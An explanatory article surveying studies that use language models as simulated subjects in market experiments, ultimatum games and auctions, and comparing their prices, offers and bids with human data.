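# Can populations of language models stand in for human subjects in market experiments?

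## Market experiments and how a language model takes the subject's place

A market experiment is a small market that a researcher builds in a laboratory. Real people trade for real money under written rules, and economic theory predicts the price and the number of trades. Edward Chamberlin ran an early version in his Harvard classroom and published the results in 1948. He gave each student a card with a role, buyer or seller, and a private value or cost. Nobody can observe these values and costs in an ordinary market, so it is hard to tell whether the price matches the prediction. Experimenters can check this in the laboratory because they chose the values and costs themselves.

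Since 2023, researchers have rerun many such experiments with language models in place of people. A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces an answer to whatever text it receives. Some researchers use the model as a substitute for a person in a study and others as a person's delegate, a distinction made by Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) in *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*. A substitute is supposed to act as the person would have acted, so it fails if it bargains better than that person, whereas a delegate that does so is doing its job. Many recent market studies were designed to study delegates, but their results are also evidence about substitution when there are human data to compare them with.

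### What the experimenter controls

People's tastes differ, so an experimenter who asks them to trade coffee mugs does not know what a mug is worth to each of them. Vernon Smith, the economist who turned Chamberlin's exercise into a research method, avoided this problem by paying people according to a schedule, an approach he set out as "induced value theory" in *Experimental economics* (Smith, 1976). In the simplest case, which Smith describes in a chapter on the relevance of laboratory experiments, each buyer receives a table showing how much cash the experimenter will pay for one, two or more units of an abstract good. The good is useless outside the room, so its value to the buyer is the cash, provided that the buyer prefers more money to less and that the payment, unlike a flat fee for turning up, depends on what the buyer does.

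If each trader trades only one unit, the table has just one number, the trader's reservation price. A buyer with a reservation price of $10 who buys at $7 earns $3, and a seller with a reservation price of $3 who sells at $7 earns $4.

Suppose there are three buyers, with reservation prices of $10, $8 and $5, and three sellers, with reservation prices of $3, $6 and $9. Counting who would gain from trading at each price gives demand and supply:

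| Price | Buyers who want a unit | Sellers who offer one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $4.00 | 3 | 1 |
| $5.50 | 2 | 1 |
| $7.00 | 2 | 2 |
| $8.50 | 1 | 2 |
| $9.50 | 1 | 3 |

At $4, three buyers compete for one unit, and those who miss out have a reason to bid more. At $9.50, three sellers compete for one buyer and have a reason to ask for less. At any price between $6 and $8, buyers want two units and sellers offer two. The competitive equilibrium is therefore two trades at a price in that range.

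The two equilibrium trades create a total gain of $9, since the buyers value their units at $18 in total and the sellers' costs total $9. The price determines only how the buyers and sellers divide this gain. Allocative efficiency is the share of the $9 that the traders realise, and it can fall even when more trades take place. If the $10 buyer trades with the $9 seller, the $8 buyer with the $6 seller and the $5 buyer with the $3 seller, all three trades are profitable for both sides, but the total gain is only $5, so efficiency is 56%.

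Each trader knows only one number and does not see the table, and theory does not explain how six people would find the equilibrium with so little information. Smith's subjects got close to it within a few rounds in experiments he published in 1962. In some asset markets, though, human traders pay far more than the fundamental value, which is what the asset is worth given its expected dividends and the interest rate.

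### Horton's proposal

John Horton, an economist at MIT, suggested in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (January 2023) that a language model could take the place of a human subject. He called such a model *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the perfectly rational person of economic theory. An economist gives *Homo economicus* a budget, some information and a set of preferences, and deduces what it would do. With a language model, the researcher writes the same things into a prompt and reads the answer. Horton, Filippas and Manning revised the paper in February 2026, replacing GPT-3 with newer models.

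They argue that language models may give useful results because the training text contains countless examples of people working out what to buy and how to haggle, along with most published social science. They admit that the published research can both help and hurt, since a model may repeat a result it has memorised.

In 1986 Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors asked people about a hardware store that raises the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm, and about 82% called the increase unfair or very unfair. In one of their reruns, Horton and colleagues put the question to GPT-4 with four different new prices and six political outlooks, from socialist to libertarian, and collected 100 answers for each combination. The simulated subjects generally rated larger increases as less fair, and those on the right objected less. This pattern is still only a hypothesis about people, because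 the original study has no human answers for most of the 24 combinations.

The three economists consider the method closer to theory than to measurement, and they write "recapitulate" where others write "replicate". Claims about people still require human subjects, but they think simulated subjects are useful for piloting an experiment. Researchers can use them to try many values of a parameter, check whether the answers depend on the wording, produce dummy data, and work out how many human subjects a study will need to detect an effect.

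Then there is the money. All the experiments in the first version cost Horton about $50, and those in the revision took minutes. This is a strong argument for pilots, where the alternative is often no pilot at all. It is a weaker one for replacing the main experiment, because a cheap answer that needs human confirmation saves only the human sessions that it shows to be pointless. The costs also grow with ambition. Saxena, Caccioli and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation*, point out that having a model write text for every decision of a large population is slow and expensive, so researchers end up trading the size of the simulated economy against the variety of its members. (Horton and both co-authors have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, which hosts the code and documentation for their simulations.)

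### Turning instructions into a prompt

*Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, in a market with three buyers and three sellers, the same size as the example above. The prompt for each simulated buyer gave the item's value to that buyer, the method for calculating its payoff and the rules for matching bids with asks, and included an instruction to maximise its expected payoff. The model had to return one sentence of reasoning and one number, in a fixed format that an ordinary program could read. The program then ranked the bids and asks, paired them off and computed the earnings, so the model supplied only the decisions.

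Markets with several rounds need more record-keeping. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026) gave each simulated subject a fixed text describing its role and the rules. Each time the program picked a subject to act, it added a second text with the history of offers, the subject's own past actions, the current best bid and ask, and the subject's reservation price. The model could then post a price, after which the program updated the market and picked another trader at random. One market of five rounds could run to 1,500 turns.

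Smith's method works because subjects earn real money, but nobody pays a language model. The model only has an instruction to maximise a payoff, which it may follow well or badly. Erdogan and colleagues also ran two-party bargaining, in which Claude Sonnet 5 tried to accept a loss-making price in 13 of 270 negotiations. In 11 of those 13, it recommended rejecting the offer in its written explanation. People make mistakes with money too, but they probably don't often try to accept an offer while recommending against it.

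Three settings come up in nearly every study. The first, temperature, controls how random the output is. At each step the model assigns a score *z* to every possible next piece of text, and the software picks piece *i* with probability exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. As *T* approaches zero, the software almost always picks the top-scoring piece. At *T* = 1 it draws from the model's own probabilities, and higher values make them more even.

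A simulated subject's memory is how much of its own earlier answers it sees in each round. A model retains nothing between calls, so it sees those answers only if the researcher includes them in the prompt. In *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) showed their simulated forecasters the full series of past prices and predictions in every round, and varied only whether they also saw the reasoning behind their last one, three or five forecasts. Because a model doesn't remember earlier calls, Horton and colleagues could ask the same simulated subject one budget question in four framings. This would not work with people, who would notice the repetition.

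A persona is a description of a person that the model is told to act as. It may be a full profile with age and income, or a single line such as "You are a libertarian". Horton and colleagues liken it to the card that lists a laboratory subject's cost of making a widget. The comparison suits a reservation price, which is a number with a clear use. It is weaker for a political outlook or an age, because the model has to draw on its training text to fill in what such a person would do. Horton and colleagues warn that the result may be a caricature.

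### Copies, personas and mixtures

A market needs several traders, and a researcher can create them in three ways. The simplest is to run copies of one model, which makes a single-model market. The copies can differ in role and reservation price, but the same model makes every decision. The second way is to give each copy its own persona. The third is to run different traders on different models, which makes a mixed-model market. Erdogan and colleagues ran mixed-model markets with four models (Grok 4.3, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5), pairing each with every other.

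None of these is statistically equivalent to recruiting people. Suppose people's answers to some question have mean μ and standard deviation σ. The average answer of *n* people drawn at random will typically miss μ by about σ/√*n*, so a bigger sample gets closer to the truth about people. The average of *n* answers from one model instead approaches the model's own mean as *n* grows. If that mean differs from μ, more calls will narrow the confidence interval without closing the gap. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026) likewise notes that more responses from a model are repeated samples from one system, not additional respondents.

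There may also be little variation to sample. In the snow-shovel experiment, with the temperature at 1, about half of the combinations of price and political outlook produced the same answer all 100 times. Horton and colleagues argue that a model is more like a random number generator than an estimator, so one trained on a wide range of answers should return a wide range. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) takes the opposite view of models tuned to follow instructions, as nearly all commercial ones are. Such a model may be able to state how opinions divide in a population but fail to reproduce that division when asked for one opinion at a time.

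Personas help when they bear directly on the decision, as political outlook does on fair prices. Demographic personas can do very little. In the moral-judgment study, prompts that varied age, gender and student status barely changed the answers. Mixing models does not reliably add variety either. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) cites evidence that different models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended prompts. Models seem to differ more when they trade. In the markets of Struski and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a trade when bid and ask were still about 50 cents apart, while GPT-5.4 mostly waited until the gap had almost closed. A mixed-model market can therefore have real variety, but only among a handful of products, in proportions the researcher picked.

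### Four meanings of "replicates"

Researchers who report that a model replicates a human experiment may mean that it produced the same average, the same direction of effect when a rule changed, the same spread of behaviour, or the same path over time. A simulated market can match the human results on one of these measures but not on another.

Policy questions often depend on the direction of an effect, and matching that direction is a fairly lenient test. Horton and colleagues had 43 models choose between two applicants for a dishwashing job, with and without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. The minimum wage pushed hiring towards the more experienced applicant, as it had in a field experiment with real employers. The size of the shift depended on the prompt. It was equivalent to about one month of extra experience, and rose to about three months, in the same direction, when the prompt also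 mentioned a typical wage of $12. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) concludes that agreement on direction does not show that a model is a valid surrogate, and that estimating the size of an effect still requires human data.

Language models tend to do worst at reproducing the spread of human answers. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) describes an "average persona", in which the model gives the typical answer and suppresses the variation around it. Saxena and colleagues measured this on a survey that asks American households how they would adjust their spending if their earnings changed, with seven possible answers. All but two of the language models they tested fitted the human distribution worse than a rule that gives every answer the same probability. Such a model can still look very human on a test that rewards typical answers,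 because always giving the most common answer earns the best score. The missing variation matters a lot in a market because trade in an asset usually needs one person who thinks it is underpriced and another who thinks it is overpriced.

Simulated subjects can also match the average human price without reproducing how human prices change from round to round. Struski and colleagues gave their simulated subjects a version of Smith's 1962 market with an equilibrium price of $2.00 and six trades a round. Over five rounds, the mean price was $1.96 among copies of GPT-5.4 and $1.95 among Smith's human traders. But the copies completed only about three trades a round, and their prices did not converge on $2.00 over the rounds as the human prices did. An early difference of this kind can grow, because the prompts for each round include prices from the previous one.

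## The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, neither gets anything. There are no counter-offers, and in the standard version each pair plays once.

Game theorists solve the game by backward induction, starting from the last decision. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, because rejecting it leaves them with nothing. A proposer who foresees this offers as little as possible. If the sum is $10 and offers come in whole dollars, the proposer should offer $1 and the responder should accept it.

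The ultimatum game is bargaining between two people, with no competing buyers or sellers and no market price. It matters for markets because market theory assumes that traders accept any price that beats their reservation price, and many people in this game don't behave that way. A responder who rejects $2 because the offer seems unfair gives up $2. Simulated subjects that never rejected unfair offers would agree to prices that people refuse.

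The lesson probably applies more to bargaining between two parties than to markets with many traders. *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen, 2003) describes a 1991 study in which Alvin Roth and co-authors ran both an ultimatum game and a market experiment in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh and Tokyo. Subjects in the four cities behaved alike in the market but made substantially different offers in the ultimatum game, so competition seems to reduce the influence of local ideas about what share is fair.

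### How people play

Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze (1982), in *An experimental analysis of ultimatum bargaining*, ran the first ultimatum game experiment, with sums of 4 to 10 German marks. Falk, in *Experimental and behavioral economics*, reports that among 21 pairs playing for the first time, the average offer was 37% of the money, and seven proposers offered exactly half. When the subjects came back a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, two proposers offered half, and five of the 21 responders rejected their offers.

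Oosterbeek and colleagues combined 75 results from 37 papers. Proposers offered an average of 40.4% of the sum, and responders rejected 16.2% of offers. Average offers ranged from 26% among 21 people in Peru to 51% among 11 in Japan. The amount at stake had little effect on offers. Going from the smallest sum in the data to the largest, relative to national income, lowered the share offered by less than six percentage points. Responders rejected less often when more money was at stake.

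This meta-analysis leaves out studies in which subjects played for imaginary money, which is the only kind a language model can play for. It also has no data on how much offers varied within each study, because most papers didn't report it. Researchers comparing models with people have mostly taken the spread of human answers from MobLab, a teaching platform on which students in many countries play these games in class.

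Rejections are concentrated on low offers. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, a later meta-analysis, most responders reject offers of 20% or less. The overall rejection rate is much lower because few proposers offer so little.

Proposers have a selfish reason not to make low offers. If more than half of responders reject $2 out of $10, a proposer who offers $2 keeps $8 less than half the time, and so earns less than $4 on average. An equal split, which responders in the laboratory rarely refuse, earns close to $5. A proposer who offers half may care about fairness or may just be good at predicting responders. Rejecting a positive offer in a one-shot game always costs the responder money, so responders' decisions show whether simulated subjects will pay to punish unfairness.

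### Simulated responders

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2023) were the first to put language models in this role, in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, which first circulated in 2022. For minimal personas, they took 500 surnames from US census data, 100 from each of five racial groups, added "Mr." or "Ms." to each, and formed 10,000 pairs of proposer and responder. Each prompt was a short story in which, for example, Mr. Wagner has $10, takes $6 and offers Ms. Huang $4. The story stopped just before the responder's decision, and the program read the probabilities that the model gave to "accept" and "reject". They repeated this for every offer from $0 to $10.

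Of the five OpenAI models tested, the smaller ones accepted unfair offers about as often as fair ones. The largest, text-davinci-002, closely matched human acceptance rates. It almost always accepted offers of half the money or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1.

The names had consistent effects. If a pair's responder was more likely than average to accept $2, it was also more likely than average to accept $3. The titles mattered too. Simulated men accepted a woman's offer of $2 about 60% of the time, while simulated women accepted the same offer from a man about 20% of the time. Human studies have also found gender differences in this game, but not consistently, so a gap this wide may well be exaggerated.

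Contamination makes the match with the human curve weaker evidence than it looks. Aher and colleagues expected the models to have read about all four of the classic experiments they simulated. They wrote new versions of the other three but used the ultimatum game in its familiar form. They also asked the model to continue a story about Ms. Huang, so it was predicting what somebody else would do. Most later studies told the model that it was the player, and their simulated responders look less human.

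Guo (2023), in *GPT in Game Theory Experiments*, had two copies of GPT-4 divide $100 in each of five rounds. The prompts included the results of earlier rounds and told each copy to pretend to be a human who maximises payoffs, thinks strategically, and is either concerned with fairness or selfish. Rejection rates ran from 0.6%, for a selfish responder facing a fair proposer, to 17.8%, for a fair responder facing a selfish one. The second figure is close to the human average, but these rejections don't mean the same thing as human ones. After a rejection, proposers raised their next offer by about $4 to $8, and responders who rejected in the third round, when rejections peaked, often said they wanted better offers later. A simulated subject that gives up $30 now to get more in the next two rounds is bargaining, and may not care about fairness.

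Kitadai, Rico Lugo and colleagues (2024), in *Can AI with High Reasoning Ability Replicate Human-like Decision Making*, returned to the one-shot game and compared simulated subjects with 1,000 human decisions from MobLab. They used GPT-3.5 and a late-2023 version of GPT-4, both now several generations old, and collected 1,000 answers for each setting. With a plain prompt, both models accepted more often as the offer rose towards half, as people do. But just below an equal split, about 70% of people accepted, compared with at most about 40% of the simulated responders. Above half, the models' acceptance rates fell as the offers grew more generous, so they were less likely to accept all 100 coins than 50.

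The team then added ten examples of human decisions to GPT-4's prompt. In a further version, they also gave a reason with each example and asked the model to reason in the same way. With either prompt, GPT-4 accepted almost every offer above 20 coins and rejected almost every offer of 10 or less. Kitadai and colleagues concluded that stronger reasoning brings play closer to the theoretical solution and makes it less like human play. This is a fair description of the responders, because in theory they should accept any offer, and a cut-off between 10 and 20 coins is closer to that than human behaviour is. The simulated responders also nearly all had the same cut-off, whereas people's cut-offs vary.

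The experiment doesn't show that reasoning was the cause, though. The examples came from the MobLab data itself, and the researchers made up the reasons that went with them, so GPT-4 was partly imitating what it had been shown. The researchers also assumed, rather than measured, how the prompts ranked by reasoning ability.

By 2026, researchers were testing whether a change in circumstances shifts model responders' behavior in the same direction as people's. People who feel sad or disgusted reject unfair offers more often, and *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) found the same shift in most of the models it tested after prompts that induced those emotions. It also suggested that the models may simply have learned this result from their training data, because the game and its emotional effects are so widely studied.

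One way to tell memory from decision-making is to change the payoffs so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. Bin Tareaf did this in August 2026, in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, with 12 open-weight models small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Each responder saw a fixed set of offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, in two versions of the game. Rejecting an offer gave the responder nothing in the ordinary version and 40 points in the altered one. In the altered version, a subject maximizing its points should therefore reject anything below 40, while a subject repeating the usual human cut-off would reject only offers below about a third of the total. The two would respond differently to offers between that cut-off and 40 points, such as 37.

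Only one of the 12 models put its cut-off where the new payoffs required. This was a small version of DeepSeek's R1 and the only model in the group trained to reason before answering. It rejected offers of 10 to 37 points more than 95% of the time and accepted 40 and above. The others went wrong in different ways:

| Model | What it did |
| --- | --- |
| Qwen3-14B | Raised its cut-off from 25 to 33 points, which was not far enough |
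| Qwen2.5-14B | Lowered its cut-off from 33 to 10 points, the wrong direction |
| Qwen3-32B | Had no cut-off in the ordinary game and adopted one at 30 points in the altered game |
| Qwen3-8B | Accepted every offer in both versions, including 10 points when rejecting paid 40 |
| Gemma-2 and Qwen1.5 | Rejected almost every offer in the ordinary game, including equal splits |

Qwen3-32B is the clearest case of a memorized answer. It accepted offers of 33 and 37 when refusing would have earned it 40, and its threshold for accepting was close to the one usually reported for people.

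An average would hide these differences. A group of models that each accept every offer or reject every offer could match the human rejection rate of 16% even if none of them weighed money against fairness. Bin Tareaf similarly argues that an overall rejection rate cannot distinguish a preference from a failure to respond to the offer at all. The test did not cover the largest commercial models, and the good result for reasoning comes from a single small model.

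### Simulated proposers

Simulated proposers have mostly been generous, and from the start their average offers were similar to people's. Guo's proposers who were prompted to be "fair" offered about $39 to $40 out of $100, almost exactly the average in the human meta-analysis, and those prompted to be "selfish" offered $29 to $31. But people offer about 40% without being told to be fair, so this result shows that GPT-4 could turn the word "fair" into a plausible number, not that it brought its own concern for fairness.

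The spread of offers is a harder test. In the MobLab data that Kitadai and colleagues used, human offers peak at 50 coins and scatter widely below that. GPT-3.5's offers also peaked at 50, and raising the temperature as far as 1.5 spread them out and brought them closer to the human pattern. GPT-4 with a plain prompt offered 50 almost every time, at every temperature. With examples in the prompt it offered mostly 50 or 40, and with reasons added its most common offer was usually 40, followed by 45.

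Kitadai and colleagues count this as another move towards theory, but the evidence is weaker here than for responders. Theory predicts an offer near zero, while 40 coins is far above that and about what the average human proposer offers. The loss of variety is a clearer change, and it came with the switch from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, before the researchers had added any examples or reasons.

Their results also suggest that personas can improve the simulation of one role and worsen that of the other. In an earlier study, the same team gave GPT-3.5 responders a random gender, age and personality. Compared with that study, removing the personas made the simulated proposers less like people and the simulated responders more like them.

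Bin Tareaf's benchmark shows the same lack of variety in newer, smaller models. Each model played at least 150 games as proposer. On average, seven of the 12 offered 47% to 51% of the points, three offered 20% to 22%, one offered 60%, and Qwen2.5-14B offered 40%. Only Qwen2.5-14B came within the preset margin of five percentage points of the human average. Each model's average hardly changed from one batch of 50 games to the next, and for five models it was the same to two decimal places.

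The average offer across all 12 models is a little over 42%, which is close to the human figure. A researcher who ran them together as a mixed population could report a good match on the average. That match would be a coincidence of which models were included, since nearly all of them make average offers well above or well below 42%.

Researchers can also get variety by telling simulated subjects to differ. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, assigned each player a greedy, fair or selfless outlook and ran 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini. The players' stated strategies nearly always fitted their outlooks, but the greedy and selfless players ended up with less extreme shares than the researchers expected. The team suggests that training on human preferences may hold models back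 from acting out extreme characters. When both players had a fair outlook, they reached a deal in every game, with all six models.

It is hard to say how closely the models' behavior resembles that of humans, because Yadav and colleagues compared the models with ranges they set themselves after reading the literature, such as at least 70% for a greedy proposer, rather than with the choices of greedy people. A rejection also led to another round, up to a limit of five, so the responder lost nothing by refusing an early offer.

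### A "Turing test" that rewards the commonest answer

The best-known claim that chatbots play such games like people comes from *A Turing Test* by Mei, Xie and colleagues (2023). They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 play six games, 30 times in each role, and compared the answers with those of tens of thousands of MobLab players, mostly college and high school students. They reported that GPT-4 was statistically indistinguishable from a randomly chosen human, but this result depends on how they defined the test.

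For each role, they drew one answer from the chatbot and one from the human data, and asked which of the two was more common among people. The more common answer won. If both were equally common, usually because they were the same answer, it was a tie. Saxena and colleagues, who reused the test in 2026, write the chance of winning as a formula:

W = Σₖ Σₗ qₖ pₗ 1{pₖ > pₗ}

Here *pₖ* is the share of people who choose option *k*, and *qₖ* is the share of the model's answers that choose it. The last term is 1 if more people choose option *k* than option *l*, and 0 otherwise.

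Suppose people choose among three options with shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. A model that always picks the first option wins 50% of the time, when the human picks one of the other two, and ties the other 50%. A randomly chosen human playing against another human wins 31% of the time, either by picking the first option when the opponent doesn't (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25) or by picking the second when the opponent picks the third (0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06).

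| Player | Wins | Ties | Loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always picks the commonest option | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A random human, or a perfect simulation of people | 31% | 38% | 31% |
| Picks all three options equally often | 23% | 33% | 43% |

A model that reproduced human behaviour perfectly would score 31%, and a model that ignored half the population would beat it easily.

As the proposer in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 offered exactly half every time. It won 66% of the comparisons, tied 34% and lost none, while humans compared with other humans won and lost about 40% each. The ties were mostly with people who had also offered half. So GPT-4 got its high score by always making the offer that about a third of people make, even though the other two thirds make different offers.

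The test misleads in a different way for responders, who stated the smallest offer they would accept out of $100. GPT-4 won 39% of the comparisons and lost 43%, close to the human-against-human result of 41% each. Yet its most common answer was $1, which is the optimal answer in theory but one that fewer than a fifth of people were willing to accept. Its answers had a second peak at $50, near the most common human answer, and the mixture of the two happened to produce a score close to the human one. GPT-4's answers also changed easily with the prompt. It mostly accepted $1 when told to play as a mathematician and mostly demanded $50 when told to play as a legislator.

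Mei and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote. If a chatbot always gave the most common answer and people varied, it would always win or tie, but a judge who knew how the chatbot behaved could pick it out every time. They defend their version of the test as closer to Turing's original idea, in which the judge doesn't know this. They add that 30 answers from one chatbot resemble 30 answers from one person, who might be just as consistent. This defence is reasonable if the question is whether a chatbot could pass for one person, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants copies of the chatbot to stand in for a population.

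Newer models still have the problem. Saxena and colleagues ran eight language models, including GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Haiku 5.5, on five of the same games, and tried two of the models with different reasoning settings. Several had higher win rates than humans have against each other. The team measured how closely each model's distribution of answers matched the human one using the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance the model's answers would have to move to make the two distributions identical.

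Averaged over seven roles, two of them from the ultimatum game, every language model fitted the human answers worse than a rule that spreads its answers evenly over the whole range. The gap was roughly 8% to 18% of the range, based on the differences Saxena and colleagues report. On the "Turing test", the language models scored 14 to 33 percentage points higher than the rule. The even spread is a fairly strong baseline because human answers in some of these games vary widely. The best decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, did worse than the language models on the "Turing test" but matched the human spread more closely.

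## Sealed-bid and clock auctions

In an auction, unlike in the ultimatum game, several people compete for the same item. One seller offers it, and the rules determine who gets it and what they pay. Economists can calculate the best bid under each set of rules, and they have decades of data on how people's bids differ from it.

In a first-price sealed-bid auction, each bidder submits one secret bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. A second-price auction works the same way, except that the winner pays the second-highest bid. In an ascending clock auction, the price starts at zero and rises in small steps while bidders decide whether to stay in or leave. The last remaining bidder wins and pays the price at which the last rival dropped out. In the simplest experiments, each bidder knows their own reservation price, which auction researchers usually call the bidder's value.

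### The best bid

Suppose three bidders each value an item at between 0 and 100, with every number equally likely. One of them values it at 60.

In a second-price auction, she should bid exactly 60, because her bid affects whether she wins but not what she pays. Bidding 70 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 60 and 70. If it is 65, she wins but pays 5 more than the item is worth to her. Bidding 50 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between 50 and 60. If it is 55, she misses a profit of 5. She doesn't need to guess what the others will do. In a clock auction, the equivalent strategy is to stay until the price reaches 60 and then leave.

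A bidder who values the item at 60 earns nothing by winning a first-price auction with a bid of 60, so she has to bid less and accept a lower chance of winning. If her two rivals each bid two-thirds of their values, a bid of *b* beats both with probability (1.5*b*/100)², and her expected profit is (60 − *b*) × (1.5*b*/100)².

| Bid | Chance of winning | Profit if she wins | Expected profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
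| 30 | 20% | 30 | 6.1 |
| 40 | 36% | 20 | 7.2 |
| 50 | 56% | 10 | 5.6 |

The best bid is 40, which is two-thirds of her value. If all three bidders bid two-thirds of their values, none can gain by changing, so this is an equilibrium. With *n* bidders, the fraction is (*n* − 1)/*n*. The calculation assumes bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average profit.

### How people bid

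Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gathered the main human results in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* to compare them with simulated bidders. In first-price auctions, people bid more than the risk-neutral prediction, so the bidder in the example might bid 45 or 50. One common explanation is risk aversion, since a higher bid gives a better chance of a smaller profit.

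In a second-price auction, bidding one's value is best whatever one's attitude to risk, so risk aversion can't explain why people bid more. John Kagel and Dan Levin found in 1993 that 67% of bids in five-person second-price auctions were above the bidder's value, and only 27% were about equal to it.

People bid closer to their values with an ascending clock than with sealed bids. In an experiment that Shengwu Li published in 2017, the average gap between bid and value was $2.48 with the clock and $6.52 with sealed bids. Li argues that the clock makes the right choice obvious. When the price is 45, a bidder with a value of 60 gets nothing by leaving and can't lose money by staying until the price reaches 60. With a sealed bid, she has to compare the outcomes for each possible set of rival bids. Later work by Yves Breitmoser and Sebastian Schweighofer-Kodritsch suggests that seeing the clock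 and learning when rivals leave both help, while deciding step by step adds little. Even describing a sealed-bid auction as a clock led more people to bid their value.

A different problem arises when the item is worth the same to everyone but nobody knows how much. Suppose each of *n* bidders gets an estimate that may be up to 20 too high or too low. The bidder with the highest estimate tends to win, and that estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 20 × (*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1), which is 12 with four bidders and 15 with seven. A winner whose estimate was 60 should then expect the item to be worth 48 or 45. People tend not to allow for this and often lose money, which economists call the winner's curse. Their losses grow with the number of bidders.

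### Simulated bidders

Shah and colleagues first circulated their study in May 2024 and had revised and retitled it by September 2026. The current version covers five models: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the small open-weight model Llama-3-8B, and GPT-5-mini. Only GPT-5-mini reasons at length before answering. GPT-4o did most of the bidding, in more than 1,000 auctions that cost less than $400 in total.

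The private-value auctions had three bidders. Each prompt stated the number of rivals, how the program drew the values, the payment rule and the bidder's own value, and told the model to maximise its expected profit. The prompts included no personas or examples of human bids. The model wrote a short plan before bidding.

To compare formats, the researchers measured the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid. For common-value auctions, they used a similar measure based on profits. Published human studies rarely include individual bids, so the researchers fitted a simple model to the reported averages and frequencies and used it to simulate human bids. The human figures below are therefore estimates, and some come from auctions with at least five bidders. In the auctions with related values, one bidder's high value makes high values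 more likely for the others.

| Auction | People | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-price, common value | 47.6% | 60.0% |
| First-price, independent private values | 24.8% | 27.6% |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2% | 40.6% |
| Second-price, related private values | 9.3% | 10.7% |
| Clock with rivals' exits hidden, related private values | 5.8% | 0.5% |
| Second-price, independent private values | 5.6% | 8.7% |
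| Clock with rivals' exits shown, related private values | 3.5% | 0.8% |

The formats rank in a similar order for people and models, but the sizes of the effects differ. The clock with visible exits cut people's errors by just over 60% and GPT-4o's by more than 90%. No model fell within the estimated human range in more than two of the five private-value formats.

The errors often differ in direction too. Among second-price bids that missed the bidder's value by more than 2%, 92% of human bids were too high, while 81% of GPT-4o's were too low. Gemini and Llama also bid too low, and only Claude mostly bid too high. In first-price auctions, however, the three larger models without extended reasoning bid above the prediction, as people do.

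Three rankings hold up fairly well. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini all made larger errors in first-price than in second-price auctions. All five models had a worse winner's curse under first-price rules. Clock formats reduced errors wherever there were enough bids to judge, but most of that evidence comes from GPT-4o because Claude and Gemini each produced enough usable bids in only one of the two clock formats. GPT-5-mini recorded no clock bids because it stated the best strategy without going through the steps.

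GPT-4o also reproduced the finding that the winner's curse worsens with more bidders. In first-price auctions, its average winner lost $2.54 with four bidders and $5.55 with seven. In second-price auctions, the average winner gained $1.30 with four bidders and lost $2.83 with seven.

When the five private-value formats are ranked by size of error, GPT-4o matched the human order in eight of the ten possible pairs. One of the two mismatches involved showing rivals' exits, which helps people but made almost no difference to GPT-4o. Llama and GPT-5-mini were the weakest models for this purpose. Llama's errors were at least 38% in every private-value format and put the formats in roughly the reverse of the human order. GPT-5-mini was within 1.4% of theory in the sealed-bid private-value auctions, so it had almost no errors to rank.

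An earlier version of the study reported an average gap between bid and value of $6.26 with sealed bids and $1.83 with a clock, and described these gaps as close to Li's $6.52 and $2.48. But values in the simulated auctions averaged only $20, so the sealed-bid gap was 31% of the average value, compared with a revised estimate of 9.3% for people in this kind of auction. The current version uses the human figures only for rankings and directions.

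### What a correct ranking is worth

Someone choosing between two auction formats may only need to know which one people will find easier, not what each person will bid. In that case, simulated subjects could narrow a long list of designs to a few worth testing on people.

Shah and colleagues tested this use in a simplified version of eBay with three bidders and ten bidding periods. When the auction ended at a fixed time, 63% of the winners' final bids came in the last period. When a change of leader in the last period extended the auction, only 7% did. People also bid late more often on eBay, which had a fixed closing time, than in early Amazon auctions, which did not. However, last-minute bidding on eBay is well known, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of it.

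The researchers also described a sealed-bid second-price auction to the models as a clock auction. This improved bidding by GPT-4o and Claude, as it had for people, but not by Gemini, which was already bidding close to its value. In the earlier version of the study, the same kind of description made bids fit the bidders' values less well overall (*R*² fell from 0.48 to 0.30). The prompts were worded differently in the two versions, so even the direction of an effect may depend on details that a designer would consider trivial.

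A model can also get the ranking right for a reason that has little to do with how people bid. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, found that GPT-4o bid an average of 82% of its value in first-price auctions and 88% in second-price ones. It also bid 88% when the winner paid the third-highest bid, although in equilibrium each of three bidders would bid twice their value. GPT-4o seems to bid a little under its value almost regardless of what the winner pays.

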